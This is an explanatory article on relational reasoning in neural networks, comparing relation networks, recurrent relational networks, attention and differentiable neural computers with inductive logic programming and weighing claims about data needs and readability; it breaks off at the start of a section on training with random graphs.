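# Relational reasoning in neural networks: architectures, data needs and inspectability

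## Relational concepts and the two kinds of system that learn them

Relational reasoning means drawing conclusions from how things are related, such as which of two stones is heavier, which tree is furthest from the gate, or who is whose grandmother. Logic handles such statements easily because its basic sentences can relate several things at once. Neural networks, the programs behind most of modern machine learning, take in lists of numbers and have had trouble with questions of this kind. From 2016 on, researchers built networks meant to do better. The differentiable neural computer (2016) has a memory for storing and retrieving facts. The relation network (2017) compares objects two at a time.

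Critics say that networks of this sort need far too many examples and that nobody can read what the networks have learned. Many of these critics work in an older branch of machine learning, whose programs search for explicit logical rules and print them out. Both complaints are vaguer than they seem, and making them precise requires defining some terms.

### Objects, relations and "grandparent"

In this field, an object is anything that can stand in a relation, such as a person, a ball on a table or a sentence in a story. A network receives each object as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A relation is a property of two or more objects taken together. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) gives "same size as" and "heavier than" as examples. A relation's arity is the number of objects, or arguments, it takes. "Parent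 of" takes two, and their order matters. "A plus B equals C" takes three. A predicate with one argument, such as "is female", is an ordinary attribute.

A relational concept is defined by relations between objects, without mentioning particular objects. In the standard example, X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is a parent of Y. The definition contains no names, so it applies to any family.

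*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains that most machine learning stores its data as a table, with a row for each example and a column for each attribute. A table works for predicting who is happy from their job and hobbies, but not for learning a relation such as "grandparent". Suppose the table lists everyone's age, sex, job and town, and that Ann's grandson Ben has the same entries as Carl, an unrelated boy. A rule that uses only these rows must give the same answer for both boys when predicting whether Ann is their grandparent, so it gets one of them wrong.

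Adding columns helps only if they encode the relation. A "mother" column does, but its entries refer to other rows, so the rule has to follow those references from row to row. Columns for each possible grandparent ("is a grandchild of Ann", and so on) also encode it, but they only list the answers for one family and are useless for the next. The list also grows quickly. A relation with two arguments has n² entries for n people, and Cropper and Dumančić count n³ features for a table of sums over n numbers.

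The same distinction applies to questions about pictures. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017), which popularised the relation network, introduced a set of simple images with two kinds of question. Answering "What is the shape of the red object?" requires only that object's attributes, while giving the shape of the object closest to the green one requires the distances between the green object and all the others.

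### What a neural network does

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training compares the network's output with the right answer by means of a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. For a yes-or-no label λ (1 or 0) and a network that outputs the probability p of "yes", the usual choice is

loss = −λ log p − (1 − λ) log(1 − p),

which is close to zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight w, which direction would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way: w becomes w − η ∂loss/∂w, where η is the size of the step. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times.

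In a multi-layer perceptron, each unit computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Every connection has its own weight. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across an image, so what it learns in one part of the image also applies elsewhere. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, using the same weights each time and keeping a running summary.

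These choices about sharing give each design its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the same data. The perceptron's bias is weak. If it receives the same nine people in two different orders, nothing in its design indicates that both inputs describe the same family. Nine people can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and Battaglia and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a perceptron would need separate training examples for each order.

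### What an ILP system does

A symbolic learner is a program that searches for an explicit rule fitting the examples. In inductive logic programming (ILP) the rules are logic programs, sets of if-then statements that a computer can run. An ILP problem, as Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, set it out, has three parts:

- background facts, B;
- positive examples, P, where the target relation holds;
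- negative examples, N, where it does not.

Each item is a statement about named objects, such as father(a, b). A solution is a set of rules R that, together with the background knowledge B, entails every positive example in P and no negative example in N. Working systems often relax this requirement and search for rules that entail as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

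One of Evans and Grefenstette's test problems is "grandparent". It has nine people, a to i, and eight background facts, each linking one parent to one child. The system receives the fact that i is the mother of a as mother(i, a). The other seven facts, given in the same form, are that a is the father of b and c, b is the father of d and e, c is the mother of f and g, and f is the mother of h.

The positive examples are the seven pairs in which the first person is a grandparent of the second: (i, b), (i, c), (a, d), (a, e), (a, f), (a, g) and (c, h). Every other ordered pair is a negative example, which makes 74 of them if one counts each person paired with themselves. One solution their system found, with readable names in place of its own, is:

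- grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
- parent(X, Y) ← father(X, Y)
- parent(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". The third rule derives parent(i, a) from mother(i, a), the second derives parent(a, b) from father(a, b), and the first then derives grandparent(i, b) from those two results. The relation "parent" does not appear in the background facts. The system built it, though its designers had specified that one extra relation would be needed.

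A bare list of the seven positive pairs would also meet the definition of a solution, and it would be worthless for a tenth person. Inductive bias does the work here too. ILP systems generally favour a short general program over a pile of special cases, and Evans and Grefenstette's system goes further: its rules cannot contain names at all. (The system, ∂ILP, is a hybrid. It chooses among candidate rules by gradient descent, but what comes out is still a logic program.)

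### The two charges

In the same paper, Evans and Grefenstette compare ILP with networks that learn procedures, including the differentiable neural computer, and write that what such a network learns is "not inspectable or human-readable". They add that it is hard to tell how far the network has generalised beyond its training data. These are separate problems, because someone could predict a network's behaviour well without being able to read its weights. An ILP system, by contrast, produces a program that a person can inspect and verify. Evans and Grefenstette acknowledge that long programs with many invented relations are hard to read, but think even these are easier to understand than a large array of numbers.

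In *Neural Logic Machines*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019) describe a network whose layers imitate steps of logical inference. They acknowledge that the rules it learns stay implicit in its weights, and leave extracting readable rules to future work.

Evans and Grefenstette say only that ILP systems tend to generalise well "from a small handful of examples". *Turning 30*, a survey of the field by Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020), makes the stronger claim that neural methods "often require millions of examples" to learn concepts that symbolic ILP learns from "just a few". This claim is about neural methods for learning logic programs, not neural networks in general, and the survey cites only Dong and colleagues' paper for the figure.

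The figure depends heavily on what counts as an example, which the sentence does not define. Dong and colleagues trained on family trees of 20 people, with a label for every pair. Twenty people make 380 ordered pairs, so a million labelled pairs would come from about 2,600 trees. *Inductive logic programming at 30*, the follow-up survey by Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), omits the sentence and names the Neural Logic Machine as a notable exception, a neural system that can handle both big and small data.

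The follow-up still makes the general charge about data, as does Cropper and Dumančić's introduction, where a table they call simplified gives "many" examples for statistical learning and "few" for ILP. To support the charge, both texts describe one neural failure, in which networks trained to add ten-digit numbers may cope with twenty digits but do badly at a hundred. This is a real weakness outside the training range, but it doesn't show how many ten-digit sums the networks needed. Evans and Grefenstette, from whom both texts take the example, treated it separately from the question of data.

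Santoro and colleagues, by contrast, state without qualification that relation networks (RNs) "are data efficient". They compare a relation network with a multi-layer perceptron that receives all n objects at once. The perceptron has to learn the same comparison separately for each of the n² pairs, whereas the relation network learns one function and applies it to every pair. This is a sensible argument from design, but they report no experiment that varies the number of examples. They also do not claim that relation networks outperform symbolic learners, and their introduction accepts that deep learning often struggles when data are scarce and the relations are sparse but complex.

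Both sides may be right, because a relation network could need far fewer examples than a perceptron but still far more than an ILP system.

### Counting data

A claim about data therefore means little unless readers know what was counted and what the comparison is. At least four quantities are called "examples" or "data", and they can differ by factors of hundreds.

A training example is one distinct labelled item, so the number of examples depends on what counts as an item. Santoro and colleagues trained their network on 70,000 scenes and 699,989 questions from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with questions about them. Their training set is about ten times larger if one counts questions instead of scenes.

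A presentation is one showing of an example to the learner during training, and the same example is usually shown many times. The CLEVR network stopped improving after about 1.4 million iterations. At 64 questions per iteration, that is about 90 million presentations, or 128 per question. Both figures are ten times higher if an iteration includes the batches of all ten machines that shared the work. Repetition is common in small experiments as well. ∂ILP trained for 6,000 steps on each of its problems, including "grandparent" with its 81 labelled pairs. Even at one pair per step, that is about 74 presentations per pair. The number of presentations to a network is therefore not comparable to the number of distinct examples given to an ILP system.

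Labels are the answers that come with an item, and one item can have many. In another of Santoro and colleagues' experiments, ten balls moved on a table, some joined in pairs by invisible springs or rods. One task asked which balls were joined, and each scene came with 100 labels, one for every ordered pair. A second task asked only how many separate groups of connected balls there were, so each scene had one label. The first task's labels also directly identify the connected pairs, whereas in the second task the network has to infer the connections.

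Pretraining data are the data a system learned from before it was given the task. Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP to learn relations such as "less than" from pictures of handwritten digits. This was possible because a convolutional network, already trained to recognise digits, turned each picture into probabilities for the numbers it might show. The result therefore depended on the data used to train that network as well as on the examples of "less than". A language model that learns a relation from three examples in a prompt also depends on pretraining data, in far larger amounts.

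ILP also relies on input that its example counts leave out. Its background knowledge includes the facts, the choice of predicates and often templates for the form of the rules, all of which someone supplies before the first example. Cropper and colleagues themselves credit the strong bias from background knowledge for the small number of examples ILP needs. It is hard to say how many examples this knowledge replaces, since nobody has a way to convert a rule template into a number of labelled pairs. Evans and Grefenstette call it a major concern that a template makes it easy to "bake in" knowledge of the answer, and for one of their tasks they compare their own template with the one needed by Metagol, a rival system. Metagol's template is more specific because it fixes exactly which variables must match, while theirs gives only the number of extra variables a rule may use.

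## Relation networks, which compare objects in pairs

Relation networks also have something baked in before they see any examples. Their designers assumed that the answer to a relational question depends on comparing objects two at a time, and they built that comparison into the network. Unlike an ILP template, the assumption involves no predicates and no rule forms, only the shape of the computation. Santoro and colleagues write it as

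RN(O) = f( Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

where O is the set of objects o₁ to oₙ, each of them a vector, and f and g are multi-layer perceptrons. The network applies g to every ordered pair of objects, including each object paired with itself, and gets one vector per pair. It adds these vectors together, and f turns the total into an answer.

Because the pairs are ordered, g(o₁, o₂) can differ from g(o₂, o₁), as it must for a relation like "parent of". The sum doesn't depend on the order in which the objects are listed, so the network doesn't have to learn to give the same answer for every ordering of a family. The sum also has the same number of entries for five objects as for fifty.

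A sum over all pairs can keep enough information to answer a question such as "What is the shape of the object furthest from the grey one?" Suppose a picture has six objects, and g outputs two numbers for each pair, both zero unless the first object is grey and the second is not. For those pairs, g computes the distance d between the objects and outputs (10ᵈ, 0) if the second is a circle or (0, 10ᵈ) if it is a square. With circles at distances 1, 2 and 4 and squares at 3 and 5, the circles' total is 10,110 and the squares' total is 101,000. f can answer by picking the larger total, because the furthest object adds more than all the others combined.

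I made up this g for illustration, and a trained network may do something different. This g also gives the wrong answer when distances are close. Two circles at 5.0 add up to 200,000, which is more than a single square at 5.1 (about 126,000), although the square is further away. Santoro and colleagues call the output of g a "relation", but nothing in the training makes it match a relation that a person could name.

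### Where the equation comes from

Raposo, Santoro and colleagues (2017) introduced the design a few months earlier in *Discovering objects and their relations from entangled scene representations*. They applied the same g to every pair of objects because of problems with the alternatives. If g processes the whole scene at once, it has to learn which numbers belong to the same object, and if it processes each object alone, f has to do all the comparing. Addition was the natural choice for combining the results because it gives the same answer in any order.

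Raposo and colleagues tested the network on artificial scenes of 16 objects, four each of four types. Each scene had a hidden graph of dependencies, which the network had to recover. For example, orange squares might always lie near a blue square, while the blue squares could be anywhere. They designed the task so that a network could not succeed by counting, as one might in a kitchen by guessing that chairs depend on tables because there are more chairs.

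The training set had 5,000 scenes per graph, or 50,000 for a task with ten graphs. The relation networks' loss on new scenes fell to 0.01 after 200,000 iterations in batches of 100, or about 400 presentations of each scene. Ordinary perceptrons of similar size still had a loss above 0.2 after a million iterations, and the smallest relation network did better than the largest perceptron.

Raposo and colleagues concede that, in principle, an ordinary deep network with enough parameters and a large enough training set should match a relation network. They expect this to become unfeasible as the number of objects grows. Their claim is therefore about how much data and computation are needed, but their experiment kept the number of scenes per graph fixed.

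### From a picture and a question to pairs

Which relations matter depends on the question. If it concerns a large sphere, the distances between small cubes are probably irrelevant. Santoro and colleagues therefore give g the question as a third input:

answer = f( Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

Here q is a vector of 128 numbers from an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads the question word by word and learns what to keep in its running summary.

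The objects come from a convolutional network. A picture of 128 × 128 pixels passes through four convolutional layers, each of which moves its filters two positions at a time and so halves the width and height, leaving a grid of 8 × 8 cells. Each cell holds 24 numbers, one per filter, and a tag for its position in the grid. The relation network uses these 64 cells as its objects and runs g on all 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs.

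A cell need not correspond to a physical object. With filters three pixels wide, each cell depends on a patch of about 31 × 31 pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap by roughly half. A cell may therefore contain part of a cube, parts of two spheres, or only background. Santoro and colleagues deliberately left what the cells represent to be determined by training. The drawback is that many of the 4,096 comparisons are between cells that do not represent objects.

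Training adjusts f, g, the convolutional network and the LSTM together, using only the correct answer to each question, with no labels for pairs or cells. Since all pairs share g, the correction to its weights from each question is the sum of the contributions of all 4,096 pairs.

### Results on CLEVR

The main test was CLEVR, which Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) created to find out whether systems that answer questions about pictures reason or merely guess well. Its scenes contain three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A computer generates each question from a small program, such as "select the red things, then count them", and gets the correct answer by running the program on the list of objects in the scene. Some questions chain several relations, such as one asking for the size of a cylinder to the left of a brown metal thing that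 is to the left of a big sphere. Johnson and colleagues also balanced the answers within each family of questions, so systems gain little by guessing from the wording alone.

At the lowest estimate, the relation network made about 130 passes over its roughly 700,000 training questions and evaluated g about 370 billion times. Random crops and slight rotations varied the pictures between passes.

The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, overall and for two of the five question types.

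| System | All questions | Counting | Comparing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for each question type | 41.8 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| LSTM, question only | 46.8 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Convolutional network and LSTM | 52.3 | 43.7 | 53.0 |
| The same with attention, as published | 68.5 | 52.2 | 52.3 |
| The same with attention, retrained by Santoro and colleagues | 76.6 | 64.4 | 75.4 |
| Relation network | 95.5 | 90.1 | 97.1 |
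| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 96.0 |

"Attention" in these rows means that the system weights parts of the picture by their relevance to the question. Questions that compare attributes ("Is the cube the same size as the sphere?") have yes-or-no answers, so the published attention model's 52.3% accuracy is barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Santoro and colleagues emphasise the relation network's 27-point lead over the best published model that used only pictures and questions. Part of that lead did not come from comparing pairs. The published model took its image features from a network that had been pretrained on photographs and was not trained further. When Santoro and colleagues tuned the same kind of model and trained all of it on CLEVR, it gained eight points. The fairer margin is therefore about 19 points, which is still very large.

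The human baseline comes from Johnson and colleagues, who put 5,500 of the test questions to crowd workers and took the majority answer from three workers for each question. The network's advantage over these workers is mostly in counting and in comparing numbers of things. On the other question types it is ahead by one to three points. The paper's term "super-human" is accurate in this limited sense, but scoring a few points higher at counting simple objects is a modest achievement. Johnson and colleagues had warned that accuracy on CLEVR is not an end in itself, because a hand-written system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might also do well.

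Santoro and colleagues list twelve questions that the network got wrong. Nine have numerical answers, and the network was off by one on each. For example, it counted three things to the left of a brown ball when there were four. The researchers suspect that the network fails mainly when one object hides much of another, or when the answer depends on precise positions. That explanation fits many of the examples, but not the question of how many other things share the green cube's material. The right answer was five, but the network answered six, which is the count one would get by including the cube itself.

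Another of their experiments suggests that errors in vision explain only some of the network's mistakes. They trained a somewhat larger relation network on lists of the objects in each scene, with their coordinates, colours and other properties, instead of pictures. It reached 96.4%, less than a percentage point better than the network that worked from pixels. The lists include every object and its exact position, so most of the larger network's remaining mistakes must have another cause.

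### Simpler pictures, short stories and hidden springs

CLEVR's questions aren't separated into relational and non-relational ones, so Santoro and colleagues compared the two kinds more cleanly using the simple images described earlier, a set they call Sort-of-CLEVR. It has 10,000 flat pictures, each with six coloured squares or circles. They trained on 9,800 pictures and kept 200 for testing. Every picture has ten questions of each kind, so the training set has 98,000 relational questions.

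A convolutional network with a relation network on top scored above 94% both on questions about single objects and on questions about relations. A version that instead used a perceptron with as many layers and more weights did equally well on single objects but scored only 63% on relations. On questions about the closest or furthest object, the perceptron version scored 52.3%, little better than guessing, which gets about half right because the answer is always "square" or "circle".

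Santoro and colleagues conclude that networks without a relational part may be "completely incapable" of such tasks. This goes further than both the evidence and the concession in the earlier paper, which has most of the same authors. The experiment shows that this perceptron, with this many pictures, did not learn to compare distances, and that the relation network did.

The third test used bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that ask questions about very short written stories. Weston, Bordes and colleagues introduced it in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). Many of the stories come from a simulated world in which people walk around and carry things. To answer "Where is the football?", a system may have to combine "John is in the playground" with "John picked up the football". Other tasks involve counting, directions or simple deduction. A system passes a task by reaching 95% accuracy.

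The relation network treats each of up to 20 sentences before the question as an object, which makes at most 400 pairs. It passed 18 of the 20 tasks. It failed the tasks that combine two and three facts, missing the pass mark by 3.1 and 11.5 points respectively. On basic induction (Lily is a swan and Lily is white, so what colour is Greg, who is also a swan?), its error was 2.1%, compared with 55.1% for the differentiable neural computer. The relation network's results come from one training run, chosen for its performance on a validation set, while the rival systems' results varied considerably from run to run.

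Santoro and colleagues used 10,000 training questions per task, ten times the 1,000 that Weston and colleagues supplied. Weston and colleagues called their figure arbitrary and urged researchers to get by with as few questions as possible. Their own best system needed only 100 to 500 questions for most of the tasks it passed, but it had help from training data that marked which sentences were relevant to each answer.

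It is also doubtful that bAbI requires much relational reasoning. In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) built a version of the relation network that can compare objects repeatedly, and trained it on the same tasks with three rounds of comparison. It passed all 20 tasks in 13 of 15 runs. To their surprise, it did practically as well when they took its answer after a single round, even on questions that depend on three facts. They suggest that the stories may contain superficial patterns that give away the answer, or that the network may compress all the relevant facts into the summed vector, with the final perceptron doing the rest of the reasoning.

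The results of the experiment with hidden springs are harder to explain in other ways. Given the balls' colours and their positions over 16 time steps, the network identified every connection correctly in 93% of the test scenes. A scene counted as wrong if the network made an error on any pair, so its accuracy on individual pairs must have been higher. It also counted the connected groups correctly in 95% of scenes. A perceptron with a similar number of weights did no better than chance on either task.

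### Pairs only, and only once

Some relations, such as "between", take three objects and don't break up into pairs. Others, such as "grandparent", link several pairs in a chain. A relation network can sometimes handle a chain, but only if g encodes partial results that f can combine.

The family in Evans and Grefenstette's "grandparent" problem gives an example. Suppose each person's vector contains their own name and their parents' names, and the question is whether a is a grandparent of f. Let g output nine numbers, one slot for each person who might be the link between them. g puts a 1 in Z's slot for a pair (a, Z) where a is Z's parent, and for a pair (Z, f) where Z is f's parent. Since a is the father of b and c, and c is the mother of f, adding the outputs for all pairs gives 1 in slot b and 2 in slot c. A 2 in any slot means that a is a grandparent of f.

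This works, but it needs a slot for each person who could be in the middle. For great-grandparents, it needs a slot for each pair of people who could be in the middle. This family has 81 such pairs, and each further generation multiplies the number by nine. The method is also tied to particular names, so unlike the logical rule, it would not carry over to a family with different names.

Palm and colleagues measured how quickly performance falls as chains get longer. Their Pretty-CLEVR scenes have eight coloured shapes, and the questions take the form "start at the green one, move to the nearest object you haven't visited, do this three times, and say where you are". With 12.8 million training questions, a relation network that compared the objects once did well on questions with zero or one move, but its accuracy dropped sharply on questions with more.

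Their remedy was to repeat the comparison. In a recurrent relational network every object j has a state hⱼ, which starts out as its input vector xⱼ. In each round the object receives the sum of the messages from the objects connected to it, and then updates its state:

mⱼ = Σᵢ g(hᵢ, hⱼ)

new hⱼ = f(hⱼ, xⱼ, mⱼ)

This network uses the same f and g in every round, so extra rounds add no weights. It generally did well on Pretty-CLEVR when it had at least as many rounds as the question had jumps.

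Sudoku is harder. The objects are the 81 cells, and each cell exchanges messages with the 20 others in its row, column and box. Palm and colleagues trained the network with 32 rounds of messages on 180,000 puzzles, which they derived from about 38,000 originals. It solved 94.1% of the hardest test puzzles, those with only 17 digits filled in. The same trained network solved 96.6% when run for 64 rounds, and a version with one round solved none.

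Palm and colleagues told the network which cells constrain each other, so it only had to learn how to use those constraints. They also acknowledge that hand-written programs solve any such Sudoku in a fraction of a second. They consider these programs better in every respect except that gradient descent cannot train them together with a network that, say, reads the digits from a photograph.

The other drawback of comparing everything with everything is the amount of computation it takes. A 16 × 16 grid has four times as many cells as an 8 × 8 grid but sixteen times as many pairs, 65,536 in all. *Working Memory Networks* (2018) calls this the main problem with the design, since the computation soon becomes prohibitive for tasks with many objects. Santoro and colleagues saw the problem too, and suggested filtering out irrelevant pairs beforehand.

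### Interaction networks, which receive the relations as input

If someone already knows which objects affect each other, there is no need to compare all of them. This was the approach of an earlier design that inspired the relation network. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, wanted to predict how physical systems move. Their network receives the objects together with a list of the relations between them, such as which masses are joined by a spring and how stiff the spring is. For each object j it computes

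prediction for j = f(oⱼ, xⱼ, Σᵢ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, rᵢⱼ))

where rᵢⱼ describes the relation between i and j, and xⱼ is an outside influence such as gravity. The sum includes only the objects that have a listed relation to j. There is a separate prediction for every object, whereas the relation network adds up all its pairs into one answer.

In each domain, the network trained on a million examples, each pairing the state of a system with the velocities one time step later, and went through them 2,000 times. For six bodies attracting each other by gravity, its mean squared error was 0.25. An ordinary perceptron's error was 79, little better than the 82 from assuming constant velocity. The network also worked on systems with other numbers of bodies. On three-body systems its error was 0.052, lower than the 0.21 of an interaction network trained on three bodies.

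Battaglia and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on graph networks, place these designs in one family and describe its limiting cases. The function g could take three or four objects at a time. If it takes all n objects at once, the result resembles an ordinary fully connected layer, which shares no weights. If it takes only objects that are close together in space, the result resembles a convolutional network. The relation network's use of pairs is one option among several, with more weight sharing than the perceptron and fewer assumptions about which objects interact than the interaction network.

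### Attention as comparison in pairs

The most widely used member of this family today is self-attention, the main component of transformers, which are the networks behind current language models. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each as a vector. Self-attention then computes a new vector for every token i:

new xᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)

The network computes the weights αᵢⱼ by comparing tokens in pairs. It multiplies xᵢ by one learned matrix and xⱼ by another, then takes the dot product of the results as the pair's score. The softmax function converts the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

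Attention closely resembles the relation network, since it also applies the same learned comparison to every pair and sums the results. The main difference is in what the comparison produces. *Ask Self, Ask Others* (2026) points out that each attention head (one of several copies that run side by side, each with its own weights) reduces a pair of tokens to a single number, whereas the relation network's g returns a vector. That number only controls how much of v(xⱼ) reaches token i, while v(xⱼ) itself describes token j and is the same for every token that receives it.

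Transformers make up for this simplicity by stacking many layers. Each layer compares vectors that already contain the results of earlier comparisons, much as a recurrent relational network does over several rounds, except that each transformer layer normally has its own weights.

Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, identified the assumptions about relations built into each common type of attention. In plain self-attention, every token may be related to every other. The masked attention in GPT-style models, which generate text from left to right, treats tokens as ordered and connects each one only to itself and those before it. Attention between an input text and an output text treats the tokens as two groups, with connections only from one group to the other. The network enforces each restriction by setting a forbidden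 pair's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

They also remark that a fully connected design needs large amounts of data to learn which relations are meaningful, and that restricting the connections could help if the restrictions match the structure of the data. They ran no experiment on this. The remark is compatible with the claim that relation networks, which are also fully connected, are data efficient, because the two claims involve different comparisons. A relation network should need fewer examples than a perceptron because it shares one function across all pairs, while a perceptron shares nothing. It should still need more examples than a network that receives the right connections in advance, because it leaves all pairs open.

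In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) tried to bring back what attention left out by training language models in which some of the heads are relational. Such a head still uses αᵢⱼ to select tokens, but it passes on a vector of several learned comparisons between i and j, plus a symbol that identifies the source. This is close to the original g. With 10 million words of training text, which is tiny by current standards, these models did better on a grammar test than matched ordinary transformers, especially on subject–verb agreement and the rules about where question words can move. Making a larger share of the heads relational brought no further benefit. On a 100-million-word version of the challenge, their best model ranked 6th of 55.

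Other work goes beyond pairs. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) uses a 2019 idea in which attention scores three tokens together. Instead of taking the dot product of two vectors, it multiplies three vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The obstacle is again the amount of computation, which grows with the cube of the text's length when the calculation is exact, according to *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026). A text of 1,000 tokens has a million ordered pairs but a billion ordered triples. That paper therefore develops an approximation that needs less computation.

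### How far the demonstrations go

Santoro and colleagues showed in 2017 that relation networks can learn these functions. Trained by gradient descent on only right and wrong answers, the networks learned to compare distances between objects in a picture, which one could reasonably have doubted before then. A perceptron given the same pictures did not learn to do this. The difference is good evidence that the pairwise form helps at that amount of data.

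Santoro and colleagues used only one size of training set per task, so their results are much weaker evidence about how much data the network needs. A network that scores 95.5% after training on 700,000 questions might have scored nearly as well after 70,000, or no better than the attention model, and the paper contains no evidence for either possibility. They also did not compare the network with a symbolic learner on CLEVR, although the exact object lists would have suited one. Finding the smallest sufficient training set would require training the same network repeatedly on less and less data, or proving a bound.

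## Differentiable neural computers, which store relations in a memory

A relation network compares all its objects at once, so it has trouble with questions that link several facts in a chain. A differentiable neural computer (DNC) instead writes each fact to a memory. To answer a question, it looks up one fact, uses the result to look up the next, and continues until it has the answer. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) presented the design a few months before the first relation network appeared.

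They objected that ordinary networks mix computation and storage. An LSTM has to keep everything it has read in its running summary, and its number of weights grows with the square of that summary's size. A conventional program can apply one procedure to whatever a given address contains, but an LSTM cannot easily learn to do this.

### A controller and a memory

A DNC consists of a neural network called the controller (here an LSTM) and a memory. The memory is a matrix M with N rows, called locations, each holding a vector of W numbers. At each time step, the controller receives the next input and what it read from the memory at the previous step. It outputs a possible answer and settings for its heads, the components that read from and write to the memory.

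A head doesn't pick out a single location. It has a weight w(i) between 0 and 1 for every location i, and reading returns the weighted sum

r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

Writing changes entry j of location i as follows:

new M(i, j) = M(i, j) (1 − w(i) e(j)) + w(i) v(j)

Here e is the erase vector, which controls how much of the old content is removed, and v is the new content. Suppose an entry holds 4, its new value is 10 and its erase value is 1. A write weight of 1 replaces the 4 with 10, while a weight of 0.5 keeps half of the 4 and adds half of the 10, giving 2 + 5 = 7.

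Unlike a conventional computer, the DNC needs these blends because it is trained by gradient descent, which works only if the output changes smoothly with the network's weights. A jump from location 7 to location 8 isn't smooth, but blending lets training move the focus gradually from one to the other. A trained network may still focus almost entirely on one location at a time.

### Three ways to choose a location

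Lookup by content works like a search. The controller outputs a key k, which is as long as a row of the memory, and a strength β. The weights are

w(i) = exp(β cos(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β cos(k, M(j)))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. This is the softmax function again, with β controlling how sharp the result is. If three rows have similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0, a strength of 1 gives them weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while a strength of 10 gives 0.993, 0.007 and almost nothing. The key can be incomplete. If it matches part of a row well enough, the head reads the whole row, including the part that was missing from the key.

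The link matrix L lets a head follow the order of writing instead. It has N × N entries, and L(i, j) is close to 1 if the network wrote to location i directly after location j. Multiplying L by a head's previous weights moves its focus one write forward, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it one write back. If the network wrote to locations 5, 2 and 9 in that order, a head at 5 can go on to 2 and then to 9 without any key. After each write with weights w, the update for any two different locations is

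new L(i, j) = (1 − w(i) − w(j)) L(i, j) + w(i) p(j)

where p records which location the network wrote to last. The first term removes old links to and from the location that has just changed, and the second adds the new link.

Allocation finds unused space. Every location has a usage between 0 and 1, which rises when the network writes there. After a read, the controller can lower the usage to release the location. New facts go mainly to the location with the lowest usage, and a completely free location gets all the allocation weight. If the two emptiest locations have usages of 0.2 and 0.5, they get weights of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1.

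The write head mixes allocation with lookup by content, so it can store a new entry or revise an old one. The read heads mix lookup by content with following links forward or backward. The controller sets the proportions of each mix at every step.

The DNC took only its lookup by content from its predecessor, the neural Turing machine, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) described two years earlier in *Neural Turing Machines*. For everything else, the neural Turing machine relied on shifting a head to a neighbouring row, say from row 12 to row 13. It learned to copy and sort lists, and also one very simple relation, "comes next in the list", where it was given an item from a list of two to six and had to produce the following one. Its error on this task was close to zero after about 30,000 training sequences, whereas an LSTM had not reached that level after a million. A network with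 an external memory can therefore need far less training data than an LSTM, at least on a small task that suits it.

In the 2016 paper, Graves and colleagues explain why the DNC doesn't use the shifts of the earlier neural Turing machine. The earlier machine needed a block of adjacent rows to store a list, and nothing prevented two blocks from overlapping. The DNC avoids this by allocating free rows one at a time, wherever they are. The earlier machine also couldn't release rows, so a long sequence could fill the memory, and the order of writing was lost whenever the write head jumped to another part of the memory. The DNC can release rows, and its link matrix preserves the order across jumps.

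### Two stops on the Underground

One test used the central interchange stations of the London Underground. The network received the map as 84 triples of the form (from, to, line), in random order. A question could be where a traveler ends up after going two stops north from Victoria on the Victoria line.

1. The triples arrive one per time step, and the write head puts each in an unused location. One location now holds (Victoria, Green Park, Victoria line north) and another holds (Green Park, Oxford Circus, Victoria line north).
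2. The question arrives as two incomplete triples, (Victoria, _, Victoria line north) and (_, _, Victoria line north). The network writes them to the memory too.
3. One read head retrieves the first instruction. The controller outputs it as a key, and the other read head finds the fact that matches it. The missing part is Green Park.
4. The head that reads instructions follows the link to the next one, which contains a line but no station. The controller combines it with the station it has just found, and the key (Green Park, _, Victoria line north) leads to Oxford Circus.

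Graves and colleagues observed this division of labour between the two heads on a seven-step journey that starts with these two stops.

A simplified calculation shows why an incomplete key is enough to find the correct fact. Suppose each of the three parts of a triple is a vector of length 1, with different names at right angles to each other. The correct fact matches the key in two of the three parts, so their cosine similarity is 2/√6, or about 0.82. A fact that shares only the line or only the starting station has a similarity of about 0.41. With β = 10, the correct fact gets about 59 times as much weight as each of these. A real DNC stores its own encoding of the triples, so its numbers will be different.

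Each station's name is a number from 0 to 999. Every training graph had its own random numbering, so the network could not memorise where Victoria is. It had to learn a procedure that works whatever the stations are called, just as a logical rule about "grandparent" applies to any family.

### Training on random graphs

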